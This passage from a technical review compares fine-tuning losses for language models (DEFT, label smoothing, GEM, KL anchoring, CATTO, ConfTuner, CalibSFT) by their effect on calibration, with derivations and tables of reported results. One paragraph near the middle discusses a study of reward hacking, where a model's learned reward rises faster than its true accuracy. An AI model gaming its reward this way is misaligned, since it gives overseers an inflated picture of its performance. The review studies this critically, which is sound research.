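where $p$ is the demonstrated token's probability and training treats $\alpha$ as a constant. The sum of squares is the chance that two tokens sampled independently from the distribution are the same. Minus its logarithm is the Rényi-2 entropy, another measure of spread. When the model is unsure, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and DEFT behaves like the NLL. When the model is sure of one token, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and DEFT behaves like DFT.

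In the two example contexts, DEFT's weights are 0.86 and 0.07, close to EAFT's. But if the demonstration in the second context contained the rival token, to which the model gives probability 0.95, DEFT's weight would be 0.95, while EAFT's would still be 0.07. When the model is confident, EAFT reduces the token's weight whether or not the demonstration agrees with the model, whereas DEFT reduces it only when they disagree. DEFT therefore pushes a confident model to become even more confident.

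The table shows where each method would settle in the running example with unlimited data, free logits and constant weights. The last column gives the average push on A's logit when the model predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). A negative push reduces the overconfidence.

| Training | A, B and C settle at | Push on A's logit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | −0.48 |
| EAFT | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | −0.018 |
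| RankTuner, without the factor $p$ | 0.47, 0.32, 0.21 | about −2 |
| RankTuner, mathematics version | 0.78, 0.21, 0.02 | about −0.01 |
| DEFT | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | +0.004 |
| DFT | 1, 0, 0 | +0.005 |

DEFT settles at these values only if the model starts out less sure. From a starting probability of 0.98, the model moves towards certainty, even though A comes next only half of the time.

This contradicts a theorem by Wang and colleagues that the alpha-family loss is lowest at the true distribution. But their proof covers a different loss, with an extra term that DEFT does not use. Without that term and with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the average loss is 0.785 at the true distribution and 0.767 at (0.66, 0.24, 0.11).

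Their experiments cover mathematics, medicine and the keyboard-character puzzles that Li and colleagues used. They test DFT in its equivalent form, the loss $-p$. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Model | NLL | DFT | EAFT | DEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.5 | 35.8 | 23.4 | 36.6 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
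| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.7 | 34.0 | 35.5 | 34.3 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 47.7 | 43.0 |

DEFT kept most or all of DFT's advantage in mathematics and did not fail on the puzzles as DFT had. In medicine, it beat the NLL with two of the four models tested. The exponent $\alpha$ adapted as intended. For Llama-3.1-8B, its average rose from 0.65 to about 0.95 during training on mathematics, which brought DEFT close to DFT by the end of the run. On the puzzles, it rose from about 0.04 to 0.45.

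The puzzle results should be interpreted with caution. Li and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of such puzzles after training with the standard loss, the NLL, but Wang and colleagues reported 0.8%. Such a large difference suggests that small changes in the set-up determine whether the model learns the task at all.

Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions after training it only on mathematics. It averaged 43.1% with the NLL, 44.1% with DFT and 45.3% with DEFT. They report an average of 41.9% for EAFT, but the ten EAFT scores in their table average 44.7%, more than DFT's. They treat this as a test of forgetting, but the model scored only 22.8% before the mathematics training, so the comparison may mostly reflect how well each model learned to answer questions.

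### Entropy after training

Yu and colleagues come closest to measuring how these weights affect confidence. They sampled eight responses to each AIME 2024 problem at a temperature of 0.2 and averaged the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's predictions. SFT and EAFT raised entropy slightly above its level before training, while DFT, TALR and RankTuner lowered it. DFT lowered it most, and RankTuner stayed closest to the original level. Entropy was highest after OverTone, a method that gives less weight to tokens the model already ranks first.

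This order fits the population optima, since DFT favours certainty and EAFT has the same optimum as SFT. But entropy alone doesn't show whether a model is calibrated. An underconfident model could improve with lower entropy, and higher entropy doesn't help if accuracy falls more than confidence does.

Accuracy on the same problems suggests that DFT made this model overconfident. Single-answer accuracy fell from 6.3% to 4.2% after DFT, even though the model had become much more certain. It was 7.1% after RankTuner and 2.1% after SFT. These differences are only weak evidence, because there were just 30 problems and accuracy was measured at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.2.

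## Softening the target or anchoring it to a reference model

A training target can reserve some probability for tokens other than the demonstrated one. Label smoothing divides this probability evenly, while other methods divide it according to another model's predictions. In nine fine-tuning comparisons, label smoothing always reduced the ECE on MMLU and lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Methods that use another model can improve accuracy more, but the studies that introduce them do not report calibration, and a model trained with an overconfident reference model inherits some of its overconfidence.

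### The target behind a loss

Xie, Ban and colleagues classify SFT losses by the distribution that each one pushes the model towards. For a demonstrated token $y$, they write this target as

$$Q = \gamma\, \delta_y + (1 - \gamma)\, r$$

Here $\delta_y$ is the one-hot target, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much to trust the demonstration, and $r$ is another distribution that receives the remaining probability. Ordinary SFT sets $\gamma = 1$.

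The target of an existing loss follows from its gradient. Cross-entropy against $Q$ has the derivative $p_k - Q_k$ with respect to the logit of token $k$. A loss with derivative $g_k$ therefore has the same effect, for one step, as cross-entropy against

$$Q_k = p_k - g_k$$

Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the demonstration contains B. The SFT derivatives are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2, and subtracting them from the probabilities gives the target (0, 1, 0). DFT multiplies the derivatives by B's probability, 0.3, so its target is (0.35, 0.51, 0.14). This is 0.3 times the one-hot target plus 0.7 times the model's current distribution. Every loss that only reduces a token's weight mixes the two in this way. The part of the target that comes from the model's current distribution neither corrects the model's predictions nor keeps them from changing.

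The implied target does not have to be a probability distribution. For Supervised Optimism Correction with $\lambda = 0.2$, its entries sum to 1.2, so the logits never stop rising.

A target for one step also differs from the point where training ends, because it can move with the model. But if $\gamma$ and $r$ are fixed, the population optimum is simply the average target:

$$p = \gamma\, q + (1 - \gamma)\, r$$

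where $q$ is the true distribution. The optimum equals $q$ only if $\gamma$ is 1 or the alternative is already right. Softening the target therefore gives up a proper loss in exchange for less overconfidence when the model memorises its data.

### Label smoothing

In label smoothing, the alternative is the uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and a smoothing rate $\varepsilon$, the target is

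$$Q = (1 - \varepsilon)\, \delta_y + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

If A, B and C were the only tokens, a rate of 0.1 would move the population optimum from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.48, 0.30, 0.21). With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, A, B and C would get 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, and the other 10% would go to tokens that no good writer would use there.

Softening the target helps when data are scarce. A model that memorises a single demonstration of A has a target probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, so its logits eventually stop growing. Huang and colleagues show that the extra term in the loss is close to a penalty on the average gap between the highest logit and the others.

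They repeated their nine SFT runs with smoothing at a rate of 0.1. These are the ECEs on MMLU without and with it:

| Training data | Mistral-7B, without | Mistral-7B, with | Llama3-8B, without | Llama3-8B, with | Gemma2-2B, without | Gemma2-2B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.073 | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
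| OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

The ECE also fell in all 18 comparisons on two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Across the three tests, accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.1 percentage points. One set of HellaSwag results may be a copying error, since the figures for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B after training on Alpaca are identical.

The multilingual follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found a similar effect in languages the demonstrations did not cover. For the models trained on OpenHermes, smoothing lowered the average ECE on GlobalMMLU from 0.317 to 0.044 for Gemma2-2B, from 0.053 to 0.043 for Mistral-7B and from 0.071 to 0.032 for Llama-3.1-8B. The smoothed models' values are close to those of the base models. In Yoruba, smoothing reduced overconfidence without changing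 accuracy.

The improvement was smaller on MMLU-ProX. Gemma2-2B's ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.087, still twice the base model's. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell only from 0.159 to 0.153, even though its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 35.0%. Heavy smoothing can also reduce accuracy, according to the study.

These gains probably arise because smoothing restrains the logits when a model trains on a limited dataset. At the population optimum, the best fit with unlimited data, smoothing would take 10% of each option's probability, but rescaling the options to add up to 1, as the multilingual study does, would restore it.

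Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. Huang and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found a clear benefit for the largest but a much weaker one for the other two. They argue that such models cannot become very confident, so smoothing, which pushes predictions towards a uniform distribution, has little overconfidence to correct. A model computes its logits from a list of $D$ internal numbers, and if these numbers and the output weights are bounded, so is the size of the logits. The entropy of its predictions then has a lower limit that grows with the vocabulary and shrinks roughly as $e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}$, where $\rho$ combines the two bounds.

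However, the limit is only meaningful if $\rho$ is small. With 128,000 tokens and a $D$ of 2,048, the minimum entropy is about 0.03 at $\rho = 0.4$ and about $10^{-13}$ at $\rho = 1$, too low to constrain any real prediction. Gemma2-2B is also an awkward case, because it benefited more than any other model despite being small and having a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its logits, but a cap keeps logits closer together, which should make high confidence harder to reach.

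Smoothing lowers the target to about 0.9 for every kind of question, including those the model always answers correctly and those it usually gets wrong.

### Confidence penalties and GEM

A confidence penalty works on the whole prediction instead of the target. It subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss, so the model gains by spreading out its probabilities:

$$L = -\log p_y - \tau H(p)$$

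Researchers first softened targets in image classification, where there are few categories. In language models, softening can raise the probability of nonsense. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows an answer about Atlantis from a model trained this way, with fragments of unrelated words and computer code mid-sentence.

At the population optimum, a token that writers never use in a context still receives a probability of $e^{-1/\tau - H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the final distribution. This probability is tiny for each token, but it adds up across a large vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens and a strength of 0.1, the best value that Li, Chen and colleagues tried, A, B and C would settle at about 0.40, 0.25 and 0.17. The remaining 18% would go to tokens that never follow the context.

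Li, Chen and colleagues propose Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM) as an alternative. SFT lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability $p_k$. GEM lowers it in proportion to a sharpened version of that probability:

$$s_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.7, the value in GEM's main experiments, GEM shifts probability to the demonstrated token mostly from the most probable alternatives and barely changes the probabilities of unlikely tokens. At $\beta = 1$, GEM is ordinary SFT. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the top token loses probability, and training stops once the demonstrated token is the most probable one.

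GEM's population optimum is provably proportional to $q^\beta$. For $\beta = 0.7$, this is the true distribution at a temperature of about 1.43, or (0.45, 0.31, 0.24) in the running example. If there are only two possible next tokens and one occurs 90% of the time, GEM gives that token a probability of 0.82. GEM is therefore underconfident with unlimited data, whereas DFT is overconfident, but it does not give probability to nonsense tokens as a confidence penalty does. GEM also slows memorisation. In a two-token context with free logits, it needs about 14 times as many small steps as SFT to raise a probability from 0.99 to 0.999, although memorisation never stops completely at this setting.

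The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on about 61,000 chat examples. On held-out examples, the average entropy of the predictions was 0.76 after GEM and 0.42 after SFT. Single responses won 24.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 after GEM and 24.5% after SFT. When a reward model chose the best of 32 responses, the win rates were 50.4% for GEM and 47.3% for SFT. On HumanEval, GEM solved 82.5% of the problems at least once and SFT 75.5%. GEM also reduced forgetting. Scores on six general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.3 points after GEM and 1.5 points after SFT.

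These results show that GEM preserves variety with little downside, but not that it improves calibration. Comparing each model's entropy with its average loss on the same held-out text would help test whether it does.

### Anchoring to a reference model

A uniform distribution treats "the" and a random fragment of code as equally good alternatives to "Paris". The base model knows better. To use its knowledge, developers can add a KL penalty to the SFT loss:

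$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda\, \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p)$$

where $r$ is now the prediction of a frozen reference model. Apart from a constant factor, this is cross-entropy against a target with $\gamma = 1/(1+\lambda)$. The model's calibration then depends partly on that of the reference. The table shows where A, B and C would settle with $\lambda = 1$ and free logits, when their true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

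| Reference model | One demonstration, A | Unlimited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain SFT) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Calibrated: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Overconfident: 0.9, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.70, 0.18, 0.12 |

A calibrated reference limits the damage from memorisation and does no harm when data are plentiful. An overconfident reference barely limits memorisation and stops the model from learning the true frequencies. Anchoring should therefore work better for models that start out well calibrated than for models that start out overconfident.

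Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add the same penalty to DFT, with the base model as the reference and $\lambda$ at 0.05. They argue that DFT on its own drifts because it gives the most weight to demonstrations that already have high probability under the model, which makes them more probable still, so the model effectively learns from a shrinking part of the data. In their medical experiment, DFT moved the model far from the base model, while Anchored SFT (ASFT) kept it close. A simpler description, in terms of targets, is that DFT gives the remaining probability to the model's current predictions, which change during training, while the anchor stays fixed.

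With both terms in the loss, trust in a demonstrated token is $p_y/(p_y + \lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.05$, this is 0.91 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.17 for one with probability 0.01, so the anchor matters most for low-probability tokens, where DFT's own signal is weak.

They trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics solutions. The table shows average accuracy for 10,000 and 100,000 training examples:

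| Training | Medicine, 10,000 | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

The anchor did not help SFT in mathematics, and in medicine it removed most of SFT's gain. Combined with DFT, it helped in all four columns. The jump in medicine with 10,000 examples is hard to explain, because DFT and the KL penalty, used separately, each left the model slightly below its starting accuracy. That DFT result is also uncertain, since another of Zhu and colleagues' tables gives 26.0 for the same setting.

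The KL divergence above penalises a model for giving almost no probability to tokens that are plausible under the base model. Zhu and colleagues found that it worked better than the reverse KL divergence, which penalises this only weakly. Keeping a second model loaded raised the memory requirement from 39 to 88 gigabytes. Training only a small add-on reduced this to 41 gigabytes but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

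ASFT does not remove DFT's bias towards certainty. In the running example, even with a perfectly calibrated reference and unlimited data, a $\lambda$ of 0.05 would leave A, B and C at about 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. At $\lambda = 0.1$, A would still get 0.83. The penalty would have to be many times stronger to bring A close to its true probability of 0.5, and the model could then learn little from the data.

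### Guidance from a teacher

Xie, Ban and colleagues designed TARGET-SFT directly from the target view. As in DFT, the trust in a demonstrated token is the model's own probability for it. The rest of the target goes to a mixture of the model and a teacher $\pi_T$:

$$Q = p_y\, \delta_y + (1 - p_y)\, r, \qquad r \propto p^{\,1-\eta}\, \pi_T^{\,\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the teacher's influence. If the model gives a demonstrated token a probability of 0.01, DFT hardly trains on it. TARGET-SFT instead moves the model towards the teacher's opinion, which may support the demonstrated token or a different one. The teacher was usually the instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

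The method had the highest average accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset, four of which are in the table. Distillation here means training on a fixed blend of the teacher's distribution and the one-hot target.

| Task | Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | Distillation | TARGET-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (NuminaMath) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.9 | 16.7 | 32.9 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
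| Mathematics (OpenR1) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.8 | 40.6 | 32.2 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 40.4 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

SFT and DFT had no access to a teacher, so distillation is the fairer comparison. In the OpenR1 row, the two methods with a teacher also had an advantage in testing, because Xie, Ban and colleagues sampled from those models at a temperature of 0.7 and from the others at 1.0.

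Adjusting the teacher's weight for each token seems to help a little. In one test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the full method scored 41.2%, while using a constant weight scored at most 39.1%.

Even a good teacher would not make the model calibrated, because the trust still depends on which token the expert wrote. At the population optimum, each token's probability is proportional to $\pi_T(a)/(1-q_a)^{1/\eta}$, which favours common tokens. With a perfectly calibrated teacher and $\eta = 0.5$, the best setting in another test of that model, A, B and C would have probabilities of about 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. Instruction-tuned teachers are often overconfident, which would make the miscalibration worse.

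### Setting the trust with a hint

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary the trust in another way in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*. They study agents, models that carry out a task over many turns by reasoning and using tools. A demonstrated turn contains a decision, such as which file to open, and a lot of incidental wording. Their method, Privilege-Guided SFT (PG-SFT), tries to train more strongly on turns that follow from the decision.

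Before training, the frozen base model scores each demonstrated turn twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the turn's next action. Let $b_t$ be the probability of token $t$ without the hint and $s_t$ its probability with the hint. The trust for the whole turn is

$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_t \max(s_t - b_t,\, 0)}{\sum_t (1 - b_t)}$$

The trust is the total increase in the tokens' probabilities from the hint, divided by the largest possible increase. Suppose a turn has two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the hint raises them to 0.8 and 0.9. The trust is (0.2 + 0.7)/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.75. The target for each token is 0.75 times the one-hot target plus 0.25 times the base model's prediction without the hint, so the two tokens have target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8.

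Li, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 recorded attempts at software tasks. They then tested it on similar tasks from SWE-bench and on three other skills. The table shows how many problems each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and its average KL divergence from the base model on held-out recordings:

| Training | SWE-bench (89) | Science, GPQA (198) | Tool use (200) | Coding (120) | KL from base |
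|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 | 0 |
| SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 | 0.073 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 | 0.043 |
| Same trust everywhere (0.35) | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 | 0.006 |
| PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 | 0.008 |

PG-SFT improved performance on the target task as much as SFT did, with almost no loss on other tasks. An older model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, solved 18 SWE-bench problems before training, 27 after PG-SFT and 31 after SFT. PG-SFT helped this model less than SFT on SWE-bench, but it avoided a drop in tool use from 102 to 48.

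To test whether the hint matters, Li, Liang and colleagues gave every token a trust of 0.35, about the average under PG-SFT. They stress that this model did worse on SWE-bench and GPQA. But it did much better on coding, and its four success rates average 61.0%, compared with 62.1% for PG-SFT and 60.6% for the base model. With so few problems and training runs, this is weak evidence that the hint improves overall performance. The control does show that a strong fixed anchor can preserve skills that the weaker KL penalty did not.

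Staying close to the base model made PG-SFT's probabilities worse on held-out recordings, where its average NLL was 0.397, compared with 0.376 for plain SFT. The damage from plain SFT appeared on other tasks.

### How strong an anchor should be

The right strength depends on how much the reference knows compared with the data. Suppose its prediction is worth as much as $k$ demonstrations of the same context. After $n$ real demonstrations, a sensible estimate is

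$$\frac{n \times \text{observed frequencies} + k \times r}{n + k}$$

If $k$ is 4, the trust in the data rises from 0.2 after one demonstration to 0.96 after a hundred. Smoothing and a fixed KL penalty keep the same share of the target however much data there is, so developers with more data should usually choose a weaker anchor, especially if the reference is badly calibrated.

A very strong anchor may also lead to more reward hacking, where the learned reward improves more than the true accuracy, if the model continues to learn after offline training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) first trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on fixed preference data, using three values of a coefficient $\beta$. Larger values hold the model closer to its reference. Each version then practised mathematics problems for rewards from a set of smaller models. The total damage from reward hacking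 rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 at 0.31 to 43.0 at 1.00 and 145.8 at 2.38.

Their explanation is that a strong anchor lowers the model's entropy, leaving it fewer ways to improve honestly. The evidence doesn't support this, because entropy was nearly the same in all three versions, between 0.81 and 0.82, before the second stage began. Their own proof also shows entropy rising with $\beta$, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to prove. For example, if the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only A earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.96 at the lowest $\beta$ and 0.60 at the highest.

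The result is also uncertain, because three values would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The same $\beta$ also set the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the offline anchor from that of the later penalty. The measure of damage includes only moments when the learned reward was ahead, although it was behind for most of the training. The study is a reason to test conservative models before further training, but it is not evidence that anchoring SFT causes reward hacking.

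Zhu and colleagues compared anchor strengths by accuracy. For calibration, NLL on held-out demonstrations is a better way to choose the strength. NLL is a proper scoring rule, so it would penalise both an anchor too weak to prevent memorisation and one that holds the model to a bad reference. But it would measure this only on text like the demonstrations, so the chosen strength could still be wrong for other questions users ask.

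## Training confidence against correctness

The losses in the previous sections depend on the demonstration, the model's own probabilities and sometimes another model. They do not train confidence on whether the model's own answers are right. Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning grades the model's attempts, but only to decide how much to train on each demonstration. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 try to train confidence against correctness. ConfTuner trains the confidence a model states in words, and it cut one model's average ECE from 0.277 to 0.108. CATTO acts on token probabilities, but its loss favours certainty over calibration. CalibSFT prepares a model's stated confidence for reinforcement learning.

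### CATTO

*CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) adds a calibration term to DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses, so it does not control the model's overall confidence.

Let $c$ be the probability of the model's top token, and let $Z$ be 1 if that token matches the demonstrated one and 0 if it does not. The ECE is hard to minimise directly, because sorting predictions into groups and counting matches gives no useful gradient. Parikh and colleagues start instead from the average of $|c - Z|$, which is never smaller than the ECE. If the top token matches with probability $z$, this average is

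$$z(1 - c) + (1 - z)c$$

Since $z$ is unknown, they replace it with a smooth stand-in:

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p_y - p_{\text{rival}})}}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the demonstrated token and $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest probability of any other token. If these are 0.7 and 0.2, the stand-in is 0.62, and if they are swapped, it is 0.38. The difference between two probabilities lies between -1 and 1, so the stand-in stays between 0.27 and 0.73, even when the model is certain.

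The total loss is the DPO loss plus 0.1 times the average of the calibration term over the tokens of each response. For the worse response, $1 - \tilde{z}$ replaces $\tilde{z}$, which reverses the direction of training.

The term has a serious flaw because, for a fixed $\tilde{z}$, it is linear in $c$ and so is lowest at one end of $c$'s range. Parikh and colleagues write that the minimum is at $c = z$, but they also explain in their appendix that absolute error on right-or-wrong outcomes drives confidence to 0 or 1. The stand-in does not prevent this. If only two tokens are possible and the model's top token comes next 80% of the time, the term averages 0.45 at the calibrated confidence of 0.8 and 0.36 at a confidence of 1.

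If CATTO improves calibration, the preference pairs are a more likely reason. Parikh and colleagues sampled about ten reasoned answers to each question from DeepSeek-R1 and paired right answers with wrong ones. A model that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer usually gives that answer a high probability. The reversed term lowers that probability, while the ordinary term raises the probability of a right answer after good reasoning. The model can learn from this to be less sure after reasoning that resembles the wrong examples.

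### Matching the demonstrated token

Matching the demonstrated token is a fair test of correctness for multiple-choice answers, because only one label is right. In free text, several tokens can be acceptable, but only the one the writer used counts as a match. In the running example, A is always acceptable but counts as wrong whenever the writer chose B or C.

CATTO reverses the term for every token in a worse response, even if the response is a solution with nine sound steps and one mistake. Because CATTO averages over tokens, a final label after 300 tokens of reasoning has only about 1/300 of the weight. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness of a response may not break down into the correctness of its tokens, and they leave open-ended text to future work.

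Their tests avoid most of these difficulties by measuring only the final label. They trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on five classification tasks, including inference between sentences and choosing the better of two summaries. The table shows averages over the five tasks, first for models trained on the task itself and then for models trained on MMLU:

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, trained on MMLU | ECE, trained on MMLU |
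|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2 | 0.251 | 28.0 | 0.258 |
| SFT with label smoothing | 68.5 | 0.247 | 28.3 | 0.238 |
| SFT, then DPO | 70.0 | 0.250 | 32.1 | 0.279 |
| SFT, then DPO with CATTO | 70.5 | 0.212 | 32.4 | 0.222 |

CATTO had a lower ECE than plain DPO on every task in both settings, but an ECE above 0.2 is still poor. Some of the gain may come from shorter training, since CATTO ran for two epochs on 500 preference pairs and plain DPO ran for six epochs. The results for models trained on MMLU are hard to interpret because, when choosing between two summaries, the CATTO model was right 29.6% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

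A selection test gives better evidence that CATTO made confidence more informative. The researchers had each model generate eight answers per question and kept the one whose label had the highest probability. Compared with greedy decoding, this raised the CATTO model's average accuracy from 70.5% to 76.2% but lowered the plain DPO model's from 70.0% to 66.5%. After DPO, the most confident answer was therefore wrong more often than the greedy one, much as the argument about over-optimism predicts.

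### ConfTuner and the tokenised Brier score

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train stated confidence instead of token probabilities. The model answers a question and then writes a number, for example from 0 to 100. A grader marks the answer as right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$). The loss, called the tokenised Brier score, is

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left( y - \frac{i}{N} \right)^2$$

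where $N$ is the highest number allowed and $q_i$ is the model's probability of writing $i$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the allowed numbers add up to 1. If the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3, the loss is 0.08 when the answer is right and 0.64 when it is wrong.

To find the best number to write, suppose the answer is right with probability $\eta$ and the model states a confidence of $p$. There are two possible outcomes, so the expected loss is

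$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = (p - \eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The last part does not depend on $p$, and the squared part is zero only when $p = \eta$. The best stated confidence is therefore the probability of being right. The table compares this squared error with the absolute error behind CATTO, for an answer that is right 70% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
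|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Squared error is lowest at 0.7, whereas absolute error keeps falling until the model claims to be certain.

A model that minimizes the loss would assign the token "70" a probability of 1, but the probabilities of the tokens in the answer need not change. ConfTuner can therefore make stated confidence reliable without correcting an overconfident next-token distribution, so it gives no reason to expect better results from beam search.

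Li, Wu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 2,000 answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets. Besides ECE, they report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling them apart. These are the averages over the five datasets:

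| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Both measures improved for all three models, so ConfTuner did more than lower every stated confidence by the same amount. Qwen2.5-7B remained poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.421 on HotpotQA even after training on that dataset. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points for Llama and by 0.6 points for each of the other two models.

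Calibration also depends on the training questions. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.041 after training on HotpotQA but 0.231 after training on GSM8K. The calculation above guarantees the best stated confidence only for questions like those in training, so a model that has learned how often it is right in one subject may state the wrong confidence in another.

Changing the whole model may not be necessary. Li, Wu and colleagues also trained a separate linear classifier to predict confidence from Llama's internal numbers. Its average ECE was 0.131, not far from ConfTuner's 0.108, and it cannot reduce the accuracy of the answers because it leaves the model unchanged.

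### CalibSFT

Reinforcement learning can also train stated confidence, but only on the numbers the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. A model that almost never writes "0.3" is rarely rewarded for it, even when 0.3 would have earned a better reward than the number it wrote.

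Their method, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning so that it uses the whole range of numbers. For each question they sample 50 responses and grade them. The confidence target for a response is

$$c^* = 0.5 \times \text{share of responses that are right} + 0.5 \times z$$

where $z$ is 1 if this particular response is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose 15 of the 50 responses are right. The right ones get a target of 0.65 and the wrong ones get 0.15, so the average target is 0.3, the same as the success rate.

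The researchers replace each response's stated confidence with its target and train on the result. They compute the loss on the confidence for every response, but include the reasoning and answer in the loss only when the answer is correct. The model therefore learns to state low confidence after its own mistakes without being trained to reproduce the mistakes.

Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that the success rate is still the best single prediction for a question under any strictly proper loss. But CalibSFT uses the NLL to train the model to write the targets as text. If the model cannot distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones, the population optimum in the example is to write "0.65" 30% of the time and "0.15" 70% of the time, at random. Responses with either number would be right 30% of the time, so neither number would be calibrated. CalibSFT also selects equal numbers of responses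 for each target value, which moves the training data further from the model's real success rates.

The results are still good on average. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on eight benchmarks in mathematics, the subject of its training data, and eight in general reasoning and knowledge. RLCR is a form of reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

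| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, general | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5 | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

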